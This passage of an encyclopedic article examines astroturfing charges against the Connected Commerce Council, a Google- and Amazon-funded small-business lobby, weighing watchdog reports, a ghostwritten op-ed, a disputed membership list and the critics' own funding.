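# Astroturf charges against the Connected Commerce Council and its replies

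## The council, its funders and the first front-group charge, 2018 to 2019

The Connected Commerce Council (3C) is a nonprofit organisation in Washington, DC, that trains small businesses to use online tools and lobbies on technology policy in their name. Jake Ward founded it in 2018. *Big Tech’s Go-To Defense*, a July 2021 article by the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a watchdog group that had by then followed 3C for two years, cites public records that date its registration to 30 May 2018. Large technology companies fund 3C, and since 2019 critics have called it an astroturf group, one that passes off corporate lobbying as the voice of ordinary businesses. 3C maintains that it speaks for its members, not its funders.

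Before 3C, Ward co-founded and ran the Application Developers Alliance, an advocacy group for software developers, according to his official 3C biography, *Jake Ward*. TTP found that Google was a member of the Alliance and that Facebook was too by 2016. In *Written Testimony of Jake Ward*, Ward (2019) told the House Committee on Small Business that he was a small-business owner's son from Greenville, Maine, a town of fewer than 1,500 people, and that he founded 3C after watching digital tools help small firms compete for customers.

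On 12 September 2018 3C announced Skills Connect, a series of training events in eight states. In the announcement, 3C said its single goal was to promote "small businesses' access to essential digital technologies and tools", and it listed cultivating a policy environment that respects small businesses' interests among its tasks. It also named its backers, a "Partner Council" of Amazon, Facebook, Google and the payments company Square, all of which sell the kind of tool that 3C promotes. Members pay nothing for 3C's services, according to Wikipedia's *3C (trade association)*.

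*Connected Commerce Council*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns, lists 3C's early finances. In the year to March 2019, 3C took in $1,651,317, of which $1,650,000 came from contributions and the rest from investments. It spent $793,116. The following year, contributions fell to $1,375,000, spending more than tripled, and 3C ran a deficit of $287,017. The page does not name donors, but because the 2019 contributions total is a round number and 3C charges its members nothing, the money seems much more likely to have come from a few large contributions than from thousands of small ones.

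### What would make 3C astroturf

Astroturf, named after a brand of artificial grass, is advocacy that an interest organises or pays for but presents as spontaneous support from ordinary people or businesses. A front group is an organisation that does this for a funder while appearing to speak for someone else.

An ordinary trade association also lobbies for its funders, hires consultants to write its submissions and brings members to Washington to tell their stories. But its funders are the businesses it claims to represent. They pay dues, choose a board and can leave with their money if they dislike its positions. By contrast, 3C loses no money when a member leaves, though it could lose a great deal if a partner did.

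That arrangement doesn't by itself make 3C a front group. The tax authorities class 3C as a business league, a category that also covers chambers of commerce, and many groups accept corporate money while forming their own positions. A shopkeeper may also sincerely believe that Google's advertising saved the shop. Platforms and merchants share some interests, such as cheap advertising, but their interests conflict over commissions and search rankings. A group that depends on the platforms' money has a reason to talk only about the shared interests.

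Four questions help to tell a front from a sponsored but genuine association:

- Who pays, and does the group disclose it?
- Who writes the words that go out in small businesses' names?
- Did the businesses it names agree to speak, or even to join?
- Who decides the group's positions?

A group can do well on one of these and badly on another, which is a large part of why the argument over 3C has lasted so long.

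### The study of July 2019

The front-group charge first came from Campaign for Accountability, a Washington watchdog whose research arm, now the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), was then called the Google Transparency Project. On 16 July 2019 the watchdog published TTP's *Plumbers, Pub-Keepers and Notaries*. At the time, the Justice Department was preparing an antitrust review of Google, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was readying an investigation of Facebook and Amazon, and the House Judiciary Committee had opened an inquiry into digital markets.

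TTP concluded that the evidence "strongly suggests" 3C is "little more than a front for the technology platforms themselves". *CfA Releases New Report*, the press release from Campaign for Accountability (2019), used the phrase "Astroturf-style front group". In it, the group's executive director, Daniel Stevens, said that Big Tech had "apparently manufactured David to vouch for Goliath". Both documents contain hedges ("suggests", "appears", "apparently") that later retellings of a charge like this tend to drop.

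TTP began with the scale of 3C's lobbying. In about a year, the group had met more than 50 members of Congress, filed at least seven comments with regulatory agencies and sent at least two representatives to testify. In June 2019 alone, 24 members from 19 states went to Washington to meet legislators, according to *Small Business Group Speaks Out On Congressional Tech Probe*, an article on the payments news site PYMNTS. This was a fast pace for a new group with a small budget, but lobbies normally do this kind of work, and it doesn't show who was behind 3C. The number of comments also slightly overstates the activity, since the seven that TTP links to in its notes all went to the FTC and are all dated 20 August 2018.

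Still, the companies might have wanted such a group because it could offer small-business owners who would tell Congress that big tech companies were good for them, which the companies' own lobbyists could not offer. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $21.7 million on federal lobbying in 2018, Amazon $14.4 million and Facebook $12.6 million, according to TTP. 3C's entire first-year income was about 3 percent of that total.

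### The money, and how openly 3C named it

TTP argued that the four partners were probably "the driving financial force" behind 3C's lobbying, citing 3C's statement that they gave "general support". But the full phrase in 3C's announcement was "general support for the series", referring to the Skills Connect training events. On a strict reading, 3C had acknowledged only help with those events.

The natural reading is still that the four partners paid for 3C's advocacy, and there is better evidence for it than TTP offered. 3C had almost no income apart from contributions, so whoever gave the $1.65 million also paid for the lobbying, and the partners are the only backers it had named. 3C also kept its training and lobbying close together. It timed its Atlanta event of September 2018 to coincide with Facebook Community Boost, Facebook's programme for small firms. 3C's *SkillsConnect* (2018),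 the invitation to the event, urged guests to "Meet policymakers, discuss why policy matters to your small business". The tax data can't prove which company gave what.

TTP's further charge, that the companies were "concealing their own role", is too strong, because TTP took the evidence of their support from 3C's public website. But 3C failed to repeat that disclosure to the people it was trying to persuade. In his March 2019 testimony, Ward praised nine companies, including all four partners, for supporting small-business jobs, and did not mention that the partners backed his organisation. In *Testimony of Jake Ward*, Ward (2019) named the same nine companies to the same committee that November and again did not mention the partners' backing. A legislator relying only on the written testimony could not have learned that Ward's group took support from companies he was praising.

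### Who wrote the words

TTP's most concrete finding concerns the comments of August 2018, in which 3C quoted unnamed small businesses praising the platforms. One said, "Our a-ha moment was when we started playing around with Facebook." TTP checked one comment's metadata, the information stored in a file about its origin, and found the communications strategist Jonathan Potter listed as author. A former Google employee had written on his LinkedIn page that he "has worked closely with us at Google on many projects". Two years later TTP reported that the metadata of 3C's FTC filings all listed Potter as author, and that he had launched the Application Developers Alliance with Ward and served as its president from 2012 to 2015.

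A document's author field usually names the person whose copy of the software created it, so Potter probably drafted the comments, or at least started the file. The field doesn't show whether Google asked for the comments, paid for them or saw them before the FTC did. TTP wrote that the metadata "hints at the true provenance" of the opinions, which goes further than its evidence. The metadata would fit equally well if Ward needed someone to write agency comments and turned to an old colleague who knew how. Potter (2012) had filed a comment on children's online privacy, *COPPA Rule Review*, with the FTC on behalf of the Alliance six years before 3C existed. It would help to know whether Potter was also working for Google in the summer of 2018, but TTP gives no date for the LinkedIn recommendation.

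The quotations are anonymous, so outsiders can't check that the businesses exist or what question they were answering. This is a bigger problem than a consultant's name in a file, which is no scandal because associations routinely hire people to write their comments. Three weeks later 3C said it would help members across the country submit their own comments, which would have been far better evidence of what they thought.

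### The Deloitte study

In June 2019, 3C wrote to the House antitrust subcommittee and promised it an analysis of how large technology companies help small ones. PYMNTS reported that 3C had conducted the analysis itself. TTP wrote that 3C described it as a joint effort with the consulting firm Deloitte, but that it "appears to have been a 2018 report that was commissioned by Google". If so, one of the companies under scrutiny had paid for the study that 3C presented to Congress as its own.

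Nobody disputes that Google commissioned the 2018 report. The cover of Deloitte's *Connecting Small Businesses in the US* (2018) carries the words "Commissioned by Google", and Kim's *Challenges and Opportunities for Small Businesses Online* (2018) announced it on Google's blog. The claim that this was the study 3C had promised is doubtful, and is the least reliable item in the 2019 report. Three months after the letter, 3C's *New Research* (2019) presented a different Deloitte study, which 3C said it had commissioned itself. 3C could easily have had that study in mind in June, when it was still speaking of an analysis it *would* provide. TTP repeated its original inference in 2021 and did not mention the later study.

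3C also seems to have drawn on Google's report elsewhere. In September 2018 Ward said that digitally powered businesses earn twice the revenue of others and are three times as likely to be creating jobs. Those figures closely match Deloitte's, but Deloitte had compared the most digitally advanced fifth of small businesses with the most basic fifth, and its doubled figure was revenue *per employee*. It had also found only an association, and firms that are already growing may simply buy more software. Ward mentioned neither the comparison nor Google. 3C was funded by contributions, so the partners may well have paid indirectly for the study it commissioned, too.

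### The businesses and the positions

In 2019, TTP cited no business that objected to 3C's use of its name. Its complaint was about how advocates were selected. TTP found that at least four member businesses had promotional relationships with Facebook, and said these relationships "raise the prospect" that the tech companies were using their ties to recruit advocates. Selection matters because a legislator who hears only from satisfied customers learns little about small businesses in general. The advocates do seem willing. Myles Hagan, who owns a furniture business in South Carolina, defended the platforms in 3C press releases in June and September 2019.

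The House Committee on Small Business heard a wider range of views on 14 November 2019, in a hearing transcribed in its *A Fair Playing Field* (2020). Ward testified that 3C had more than 2,500 members, and ended by thanking the committee on behalf of "tens of millions" of businesses. On the same panel, Allyson Cavaretta, a Maine hotel owner, complained that Google was steering guests away from direct bookings. Molson Hart, a toy seller, said that Amazon's charges had risen from 33 cents of each dollar of his sales there in 2013 to 50 cents in 2018, though he also called Amazon a good company. Another seller, Theo Prodromitis, credited Amazon with reviving her business. Representative Jared Golden of Maine then told Ward that he had looked for 3C's members on its website and found only an invitation to sign up. "I would love to know who I am talking to," he said. The transcript records no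 answer from Ward, who had little chance to give one because Golden turned straight to another witness.

It is harder to establish who decided 3C's positions. TTP wrote that small-business owners do not run 3C, and counted at least six staff members or consultants who had worked for Google, Amazon or trade groups that the two companies fund. That count would treat a former Google employee the same as a former employee of an association with Google among its members, and it includes Ward because of the Alliance. Past jobs are decent evidence of people's sympathies and contacts, but poor evidence that they took instructions from the companies.

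Business owners had a formal say in 3C. For the year to March 2020, ProPublica lists seven directors, of whom only Ward, the chair, was paid. The other six included Stella Crewse, chief executive of a Missouri plumbing company, and Jeremy Howie, whose marketing firm specialised in Facebook advertising, according to TTP. 3C also set up a President's Council of small-business leaders to help shape its "priorities and programming". The examples 3C gave of that work were educational resources, events and research, and did not include lobbying positions.

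It is hard to find a position in 3C's statements from these two years that its partners would have disliked. When the committee's senior Republican asked Ward to rate the need for new regulation from zero to ten, Ward said two. The nearest he came to criticism was to call discussion of how big tech and small business share the benefits "warranted and welcomed". In March 2019 he asked for a single federal privacy law and added that, if it worked well, "we do not need small business exemptions". This was odd, because small-business lobbies usually ask for exemptions. By TTP's account, the technology companies were seeking a single federal law that could override California's. There is also an innocent explanation, since one clear law is cheaper to obey than dozens, and someone who sells Facebook advertising for a living could want Facebook left alone without being told to. TTP produced no contract,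 minute or email in which a partner told 3C what to say.

3C does not appear to have answered the study in 2019. On the day the study was released, 3C issued a statement about a House hearing on digital markets. In it, Ward said that claims of monopolistic behaviour "betray a misunderstanding of how the digital world works", but he did not mention TTP. The next entry on 3C's blog, on 9 September, was about investigations by state attorneys general. Ward came closest to replying at the November hearing, where he said that he was "not here to defend big tech" and that the companies were "more than capable of defending themselves". He said he had come to defend small businesses from the unintended consequences of overreacting.

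## The ghostwritten opinion piece and the claim of independence, 2020 to 2021

Two months before Ward told the House committee that he was not there to defend big tech, 3C had written most of a newspaper article defending it. David Espinoza, a boot-maker in Phoenix, had put his name to the piece. The Washington Post revealed 3C's role on 10 June 2020, in a report that also ran in the Daily Herald as *Amazon, Facebook and Google turn to deep network of political allies*. The date comes from the web address of the Post's report, which Hahne reproduced in *Astroturfing in action* (2020).

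### David Espinoza's article

On 9 September 2019 fifty US states and territories opened an investigation into whether Google had illegally raised the cost of online advertising and skewed its search results, as Segarra reported in *State Attorneys General Open Antitrust Investigation Into Google* (2019). Arizona's attorney general sat on the committee leading the investigation. A few days later the Arizona Capitol Times published Espinoza's article online. In it he was "amazed and a little dumbfounded" by the regulators' campaign and added that "if it ain't broke, don't fix it".

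Espinoza told the Post that 3C had approached him after he took part in a Google seminar on digital tools for small businesses. 3C then wrote the article "largely on his behalf", as the Post put it, and the published version did not disclose this.

3C's press release *Antitrust Inquiries Into Big Tech Concerns Small Business Owners* (2019), issued on the day the investigation opened, fits this account. It gives the name of Espinoza's firm as "Espinoza Book Maker" and quotes him as "amazed and a little dumbfounded". That is the article's most memorable phrase, and it had therefore gone through 3C's office before the newspaper printed it. Espinoza may still have coined it, perhaps on the phone to someone at 3C who then built an article around it.

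In the same release 3C quoted Courtney Caldwell of ShearShare, a Texas company that matches hair stylists with empty salon space. Several of her phrases, including the warning that a mistake "could be disastrous to millions of hard-working Americans", appear almost unchanged in an opinion piece that Tye Caldwell, the company's co-founder, wrote for the North Dallas Gazette. He did not mention 3C. Neither did Wise (2020), in *Colorado small businesses depend on big-tech partners*, although she had hosted a seminar for 3C in 2018 and TTP later identified her as a member of 3C's board. The Post reported that 3C had helped to produce opinion pieces besides Espinoza's, but nobody has shown that it wrote these two, and the Caldwells might easily have shared a text because they worked at the same company.

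Politicians and chief executives routinely sign articles that their staff write, and most readers know it. But Espinoza's article was useful because it came from a boot-maker. An official reading it would have taken it as a sign that the investigation had upset a local shop owner enough to make him write. A former Google communications worker explained the appeal to the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in remarks that Alphabet workers news (2020) extracted in *Alex Kantrowitz*: "a local small business that has ten employees? That goes much further." David Chavern, who headed a publishers' trade group, told Kantrowitz that newspapers could still run such pieces if they asked who was behind them and told readers, which in Espinoza's case would have taken one line at the foot of the article.

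3C also disclosed too little to Espinoza. He was a member, yet he told the Post that he had not known of 3C's relationship with Google until the paper contacted him that week. He could have found the partners' names on 3C's website, but a group that writes an article for a member about a company under investigation ought to tell him that the company supports the group.

His opinion could still have been sincere. When he learned that Google backed 3C, he said "I'm not surprised" and continued to support Google, whose advertising tools had helped him reach customers across the country. The Post did not report that anyone had paid or pressured him. It is unknown whether he had any view of the antitrust investigation before 3C approached him. He could have been grateful for Google's advertising without ever having considered whether Google overcharges for it.

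It is also unclear how 3C found him. Google may have passed on his name, or someone from 3C may have attended the seminar. If Google did, the company helped recruit someone to defend it. The question of Google's role in recruiting its defenders came up again years later, over its mailing lists in California.

### The letters to governors and Congress

In May 2020, while the pandemic kept shops across the country closed, 3C began a much larger campaign of letters to state governors. More than 200 Texans signed the letter to Governor Greg Abbott, according to 3C's *Texas Governor Abbott Urged to Protect E-Commerce Tools for Small Business*. 3C reported over 300 signers in Pennsylvania, 126 in North Carolina and 73 in Iowa. Its *More Than 3,300 American Small Businesses Ask Governors to Protect Digital Tools* (2020) put the total at 3,307 across all 50 states by mid-June.

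The Texas letter to Abbott called it "the wrong time to demand changes in digital technology operations". In its announcement, 3C warned of "controversial campaigns against U.S. tech companies like Google". Texas was then leading the states' investigation of Google, and Ward was open about the connection. He told a reporter that the Texas attorney general seemed ready to sue, in an article that 3C reposted as *Colorado businesses ask Polis to back Big Tech*. The pandemic was a weak reason to delay, though, because antitrust cases take years, and a suit filed that summer was unlikely to take away anyone's email or advertising before the shops reopened.

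3C supplied much of the wording. TTP found that it had offered business owners a template warning that regulation and "court-ordered solutions will inevitably slow down our recovery". Petitions normally work this way, and people who sign one presumably agree with it. The individual testimonials are harder to explain. In 3C's *Arizona Governor Ducey Urged to Protect E-Commerce Tools for Small Business* (2020), Ian Ferguson, who owns a business in Phoenix, said that without Google Drive he could not have "maintained the same level of service for our customers across Arizona". Two weeks later Carl Ecklund, a Colorado builder, told Colorado Politics that without digital tools he could not have "maintained the same level of service for my customers across Colorado". Both men also said they were lucky to have "so many free and low-cost digital platforms and tools". 3C very probably drafted these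 testimonials too and had the owners approve them.

On 21 July 2020, 3C wrote to the House antitrust subcommittee, which was about to question the chief executives of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Ward alone signed the letter, on behalf of "more than 10,000 small business members". Eight months earlier he had told Congress that 3C had more than 2,500. He did not explain the fourfold rise or mention that three of the four companies were 3C's partners. His written testimony of 2019 had also omitted the partnerships.

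Ward also told the subcommittee that 30 percent of small businesses would have closed all or part of their operations without digital tools, a figure he said came from research 3C had recently commissioned. Two months earlier, Google and 3C had jointly released a report on this subject, *Digitally Empowered*, and TTP describes their pandemic papers as Google-funded. It seems likely that Ward's figure came from that work. If so, he was giving Congress evidence that one of the companies under investigation had helped pay for.

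### Ward's defence

Ward gave the Post a fuller answer than he had in 2019 to the charge that 3C served the technology companies. He said 3C represented thousands of small businesses, not Silicon Valley's largest companies. He had set out to connect small firms with large ones, he said, but policy disputes soon got in the way, and he ended up defending Amazon, Facebook and Google because that was better for the businesses 3C represented. He said 3C owed it to its members "to protect the existing model and promote the market", which he thought was working very well. 3C often encouraged founders to share their views in public, and he said that without that work regulators and readers would never hear from small businesses. He said of 3C's partners, "We don't lobby on their behalf," and added that 3C did not advocate their "larger positions".

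Google's spokeswoman, Julie Tarallo McAlister, said in a statement that the company supports a range of organisations like 3C that are "working to help small businesses grow and prosper online". The statement leaves open how much Google gave and whether it knew about articles like Espinoza's. Amazon and Facebook declined to comment.

Ward is partly right about the unheard voices. A boot-maker with a shop to run is unlikely to follow a multistate antitrust case, let alone write to a newspaper about it, and trade associations exist partly to do that for him. But if 3C writes the article, the opinion that reaches the regulator is 3C's, even if Espinoza consented to it. 3C also brought forward only satisfied customers, though dissatisfied ones, such as the hotel owner and the toy seller who complained to the House committee in November 2019, had businesses to run too.

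Whether 3C lobbied for its partners depends on what "on their behalf" means. 3C certainly lobbied. Besides sending the letters, Ward met Colorado's attorney general, and in June 2020 3C answered a request from Ohio's attorney general for comments on whether to regulate search engines. Nothing published in these years contradicts Ward if he meant only that no partner gave him orders, but 3C's own writing contradicts him if he meant that it did not argue the partners' case. In an undated essay, *Everyone Wins in a Healthy Market*, 3C wrote that accusations of monopolistic behaviour by big tech "are not simply unfounded; they are bad for business". A small business can fairly object that a remedy would hurt it. But the claim that the accusations are unfounded is the companies' own defence, and a plumber or a boot-maker has no special knowledge of whether it is true.

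Ward's letter to the subcommittee provides a better test of 3C's independence. He argued that small businesses are the platforms' customers too, and that they benefit from "robust competition between Facebook and Google for advertising dollars". This is a good point, but it counts against 3C's position. The states were investigating whether Google had illegally raised advertising prices. If it had, 3C's members had been overpaying, and a group acting for advertisers would have had good reason to want an answer. Ward told Colorado Politics that 3C was not opposed to regulating technology companies, and that he favoured "anything that keeps the price low for my network". Yet on the day the investigation opened, 3C accused the attorneys general of "riding the political bandwagon".

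A member might still have reasonably preferred the prices it knew to the uncertainty of a lawsuit, but 3C published no survey or vote in which its members expressed that preference.

### The same few businesses

In its July 2021 article, TTP found that technology companies and the groups they fund "tap many of the same small businesses again and again". Its main example was Morgan Miller Plumbing, a company in Grandview, Missouri, that repairs water heaters and sewer lines.

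Stella Crewse, the plumbing company's chief executive and a 3C board member, had written to a newspaper that limits on data collection could hurt her firm and millions of others. She had also criticised Missouri's attorney general for joining an antitrust suit against Google. The company's founder, Jeff Morgan, appeared in Facebook's publicity campaign against a privacy change on Apple's iPhones. Google profiled the business in a campaign of its own, with a link to a report that Google and 3C had produced together. 3C also cited an unnamed "decades-old plumbing company in Missouri", presumably the same one, in its essay on healthy markets.

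Some of this is normal publicity, since companies look for satisfied customers who speak well and go back to those who have agreed before. Facebook's campaign against Apple was separate from 3C's work, and an overlap in participants doesn't show that one office directed both. TTP also relied on examples and did not count how often the same firms appeared among all those 3C had put forward.

The finding matters more for 3C's board. Business owners on the board are among the better evidence that 3C answers to small businesses, but the three whom TTP discussed all had ties to Facebook. Jeremy Howie and Victoria Wise belonged to Facebook's Small Business Council, a group with special access to the company's staff and products, and so did Morgan, the founder of Crewse's firm. Howie had also tested unreleased Facebook products. Their businesses did depend on the platforms, and they may have believed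 everything they said. But they were much less likely than most small-business owners to push 3C to oppose Facebook.

TTP's evidence also bears on Ward's statement that 3C did not advocate the partners' "larger positions". By 2021 3C and Facebook were both backers of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that argued for protecting American technology companies so that the country would not fall behind China. That summer 3C announced that more than 6,000 "small businesses and their supporters" had signed a letter to Congress against new antitrust bills. The signatories were therefore not all businesses. 3C had sought signatures through Facebook advertisements, one of which set the words "Stand Up for American Free Enterprise" against a picture of Xi Jinping and the Chinese flag. That advertisement was about competition with China rather than the price small businesses pay for online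 ads.

TTP hedged the word "front" in this article, as it had in 2019. In the accompanying press release, *Big Tech Uses Small Businesses as a PR Shield* (2021), Campaign for Accountability wrote without hedging that 3C "in reality serves as a front for Big Tech".

### Who funds the critics

Campaign for Accountability was open to a similar charge. In June 2020 the Post reported that the group did not list its current backers and would not fully disclose them, but said it was not taking corporate contributions. At least one corporation had funded its work before. In 2016 Ken Glueck, a senior vice president of the software company Oracle, told Roberts that Oracle was "absolutely a contributor (one of many)" to the Google Transparency Project, as TTP was then called (*Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group*, 2016). Oracle was fighting Google in court at the time. Daniel Stevens, then the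 watchdog's deputy director, would not name the other donors, and Roberts applied the word "astro-turfing" to the watchdog itself.

Google made the same complaint in 2017, after the watchdog criticised its payments to academics. In *Responding to the "Campaign for Accountability" report on academic research*, the company called it ironic to be lectured on disclosure by a group that "consistently refuses to name its corporate funders". Oracle told Fortune (2017) that it had nothing to do with that report. TTP has more recently named several foundations among its funders on its *about us* page, including the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations, and said that it takes no corporate donations. Pixel Envy's *My 'Not a Shadowy Nonprofit Group' T-Shirt Has People Asking Questions* could not establish when Oracle had given its money, so it remains unclear whether any of the money supported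 the work on 3C.

The complaint is fair. In 2020, 3C was more open about its backers than its chief critic, Campaign for Accountability, because it at least named its partners on its website. But Campaign for Accountability publishes its arguments under its own name and does not attribute them to shopkeepers.

Money from a rival of Google would help explain why TTP looked for Google's allies and not Oracle's. It is also a reason to check what TTP leaves out, such as the second Deloitte study. It has no bearing on who wrote Espinoza's article, because Espinoza himself told the Post, whose owner, Jeff Bezos, was then running Amazon, one of 3C's partners. Nor does it affect the letters, which are 3C's own, or 3C's tax return, which lists Crewse as a director. Calling 3C a "front" is a judgement based on such documents, and TTP's funding gives readers a reason to treat that judgement with caution.

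## The disputed membership list and the European complaints, 2022

In March 2022 reporters tested 3C's claim to speak for small businesses by asking businesses on its membership list whether they belonged, which TTP had not done.

3C was then campaigning against a set of antitrust bills that the House Judiciary Committee had approved in June 2021 (Moore, 2021, *Big Tech-Funded Groups Lobby Against Antitrust Bills*). By 2022 the main dispute was over the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have barred the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of competitors that depend on the platforms. Amazon, for example, could not have ranked its own-brand batteries above another seller's simply because they were its own.

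In *Breaking Integrated Digital Tools and Services Hurts Small Businesses* (2022), 3C argued that such laws would limit owners' ability to use platforms' tools. The worry had some basis, since Google shows a shop's map listing alongside its search results and might separate the two if it faced penalties for favouring its own services. But a merchant competing with Amazon's own brands on Amazon had reason to want the bill. Small businesses had interests on both sides, so it mattered how many of them 3C actually represented.

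### The directory

In 2019 Representative Golden looked for 3C's members on its website and found none. 3C later published a directory of about 5,000 businesses there, then took it down in late February 2022. On 30 March Politico and CNBC reported what some of those businesses had told them.

Politico contacted 70 of the listed businesses, and 61 said they were not members, according to Techdirt's *Amazon, Google Busted Faking Small Business Opposition To Antitrust Reform*. Many of the 61 added that they were not familiar with 3C. EcomCrew's *Amazon- and Google-Funded "Grassroots" Activist Group* says that all 61 were unfamiliar with it, but Techdirt's version is safer because it quotes Politico directly. Fight for the Future (2022), a digital rights group that was campaigning for the antitrust bills, said that Politico's reporter had called almost 200 businesses and that dozens had never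 heard of 3C.

Javers (2022) reported in *A "grassroots" activist group of small business owners was bankrolled by Google* that CNBC had found more than 20 owners who were puzzled to learn that 3C had listed them as members. Clay Montgomery, a blacksmith near Mingus, Texas, said he had never heard of 3C and would never join a technology lobby in Washington, since he was no good with technology. Christine Little, who owns a towing company in South Carolina, was fairly sure she would have remembered joining. The owners of a barbershop in Texas and a hair salon in Minnesota had not heard of 3C either.

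3C's spokesman, Chris Grimm, told CNBC that 3C had removed the directory because it had fallen behind on updates. He put the current membership at more than 16,000, three times the number in the directory. He did not supply a list, so outsiders could not check the new figure as they could the directory.

3C also had real members who defended it. Alfred Mai, who sells card games on Amazon, told CNBC he feared the bills might lead Amazon to close its marketplace to outside sellers. He said he was not repeating an Amazon lobbyist's opinions. Salil Gandhi, a Chicago marketer on 3C's board, recalled weekly video calls during the pandemic at which 15 to 30 owners discussed their problems. He said nobody had ever told him what to say. Mimi Striplin, a jeweller in South Carolina and former board member, valued 3C's updates on legislation that might make her digital tools more expensive.

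These members fit the older charge in TTP's *Working the Refs* that technology companies used groups like 3C to cultivate a "hand-picked group" of owners. The reporters had found people on 3C's list who took no part in the group. Both could be true, since 3C could have had a small core of active supporters who spoke for it and a long list of names that made the core look representative.

### How much the 61 of 70 can show

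Of Politico's 70 businesses, 61 (87 percent) denied being members. If Politico had drawn them at random from the directory of 5,000, the 95 percent confidence interval for the whole list would run from about 77 to 93 percent, or about 3,850 to 4,650 businesses.

But neither Techdirt nor EcomCrew explains how Politico chose the businesses, and the arithmetic doesn't account for how they were chosen. A reporter who doubted the list might well have started with the names that looked most out of place, but could equally have worked down the page or called only businesses whose phone numbers were easy to find.

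Politico may have called almost 200 businesses and got answers from 70, which would reconcile the accounts, though that is a guess. If so, about 130 businesses never answered, and they may have differed from those that did. Even if all 130 were willing members, the 61 denials would amount to about 30 percent of the businesses called, which is a lot of errors for a membership list.

It also matters whether the owners were denying membership or any knowledge of 3C. An owner who says she is not a member may still know 3C, having attended one of its workshops without thinking of that as joining. An owner who has never heard of 3C may have been listed without signing up, or may have signed up at an event he remembers as Facebook's or Google's. Such confusion is plausible because 3C timed its 2018 Atlanta training to coincide with a Facebook programme. Someone who signed up and forgot did join,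 but a legislator would have little reason to count him as a supporter. Businesses also change hands, and whoever answers the phone may not have filled in the form.

The most damaging possibility is that 3C listed businesses that had never signed up. The owners' accounts are evidence of this, but memory alone can't prove it. 3C was in a much better position to settle the matter, since a dated sign-up form for Montgomery's shop would have answered him. CNBC's report doesn't indicate that 3C produced one. Even if privacy concerns kept 3C from giving a member's details to a reporter, it could have shown any such form to Montgomery.

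### Retzlaff's reply and the question of consent

Rob Retzlaff, 3C's executive director, answered CNBC in a statement that ArnoldIT's *Do Amazon and Google Shape Information to Advance Their Legislative Agenda?* (2022) reproduces. He said that all members "affirmatively sign up – at events, online, or through a personal connection", and that thousands had opened emails, answered surveys, attended events or communicated with legislators. He asked CNBC not to suggest that 3C was "an astroturf organization that puts words in people's mouths" or to use "outdated membership information to distract readers from legitimate concerns of small businesses".

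The complaint about outdated information is partly fair. CNBC was using a list that 3C had already withdrawn, and any list of 5,000 small businesses will soon include some that have closed or been sold. But the businesses on an old list should at least be former members, so the list's age doesn't explain why some owners say they never joined.

Retzlaff's objection to the astroturf label is weaker. The directory did not attribute any opinion to Montgomery, but 3C had written most of David Espinoza's newspaper article.

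Even if every listed business had signed something, his account of how people join leaves it unclear whether an owner who signs up at an event agrees to let 3C count her as a member when it lobbies Congress.

Trade associations don't ask their members to approve each position, and it would be unreasonable to require that of 3C. Members of an ordinary association accept its lobbying by knowingly joining and staying. But 3C charges no dues, so its members get no yearly invoice to remind them that they belong, and a business owner can stay on the list for years without noticing.

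To consent to lobbying, an owner would at least have to know that she was joining a group that lobbies, and preferably who funded it. A form that offered only training or a newsletter would not meet that standard. (3C's present sign-up form promises a monthly newsletter and "other critical updates", but it isn't evidence of what people saw before 2022.) The activities that Retzlaff listed also differ greatly as evidence. An owner who writes to her senator has clearly taken part in 3C's lobbying, whereas one who opens an email may not read it. Retzlaff combined them in a single count of "thousands", so readers can't tell how many members had done anything political.

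3C used its membership total as a political argument, as in Ward's 2020 letter to the House antitrust subcommittee. A reader would have assumed that the businesses it counted knew they were members.

### The funders and the critics

In 2019, TTP had to infer that 3C's partners were paying for its advocacy. In 2022, 3C's spokesman, Grimm, confirmed to CNBC that Google and Amazon were the group's only current financial supporters. The amounts they gave remained private.

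The other two original partners had left. A source told CNBC that Facebook had ended its involvement, and Block, formerly Square, said it was not a partner. 3C removed Square's logo from its website after CNBC asked about it.

3C spent $400,000 on lobbying in 2021, according to Center for Responsive Politics figures cited by CNBC. It had also spent more than $600,000 on Facebook advertising since 2018. In a March 2022 advertisement, 3C warned that Amazon's marketplace was at risk and asked sellers to fill in a survey to help fight the legislation. This is hard to reconcile with Ward's statement in 2020 that 3C did not lobby on its partners' behalf. Sellers like Mai had a stake in the marketplace, but so did Amazon, one of the two companies that funded 3C.

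Fight for the Future called 3C "essentially a fraud". Its director, Evan Greer, accused Amazon and Google of "funding lies and astroturf operations" because they could not win an honest debate. "Fraud" goes too far for an organisation with members like Gandhi and Mai. Fight for the Future was also promoting its own campaign, a day of action on 4 April in support of the antitrust bills, which it described as "actually" grassroots. The event's backers included Yelp and the search engine DuckDuckGo, which both compete with Google. Fight for the Future named those companies in its press release, but 3C had given readers of Espinoza's article no such information.

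Stacy Mitchell called 3C's use of the names "stunning", Techdirt reported. Mitchell is co-director of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which organises small businesses in favour of regulating Amazon and other platforms. Representative Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican who was sponsoring legislation against the companies, said he was not surprised that their "so-called grassroots support is fraudulent". According to Techdirt, neither Google nor Amazon would discuss whether anyone had used the businesses' names without permission. Google told CNBC that many small businesses were worried about the bills and that it was encouraging them to contact Congress.

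3C's opponents also claimed large memberships. Three weeks before the reports, Small Business Rising (2022), a coalition on the other side of the Amazon debate, described itself as nearly 30 associations "representing over 150,000 small and independent businesses". A sports shop in one of those associations, the National Sporting Goods Association, may never have heard of the coalition, but it would presumably know that it belonged to the association, and a sceptical legislator could ring the association to check.

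3C continued its campaign after the reports. On 23 June it published *Small Business Leaders Overwhelmingly Oppose Tech Antitrust Legislation* (2022), which announced a survey of 1,000 people it had commissioned. The fieldwork had begun on 29 March, the day before the reports appeared. In the survey, 87 percent of small-business leaders said they were concerned that proposals like the American Innovation and Choice Online Act would make digital tools more expensive and harder to use. The headline presents this concern as opposition to legislation, though a person can worry about a bill's possible effects without opposing it. The stated margin of error, 3.1 percentage points, covers only random sampling error and not the effect of question wording.

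By contrast, the 908 respondents to a survey by Mitchell's institute named Amazon's market dominance as the biggest threat to independent retailers, according to Near Media's *Google Astroturfing, Amazon Threatens SMBs, Privacy Not Personalization*. In a companion survey of 94 businesses that sold on Amazon, 60 said they had no viable alternative. Each organisation had asked about the danger it was campaigning against, and owners could easily have held both worries. No survey of small businesses' concerns could have shown that 3C's listed members had agreed to join.

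### The complaints in Brussels

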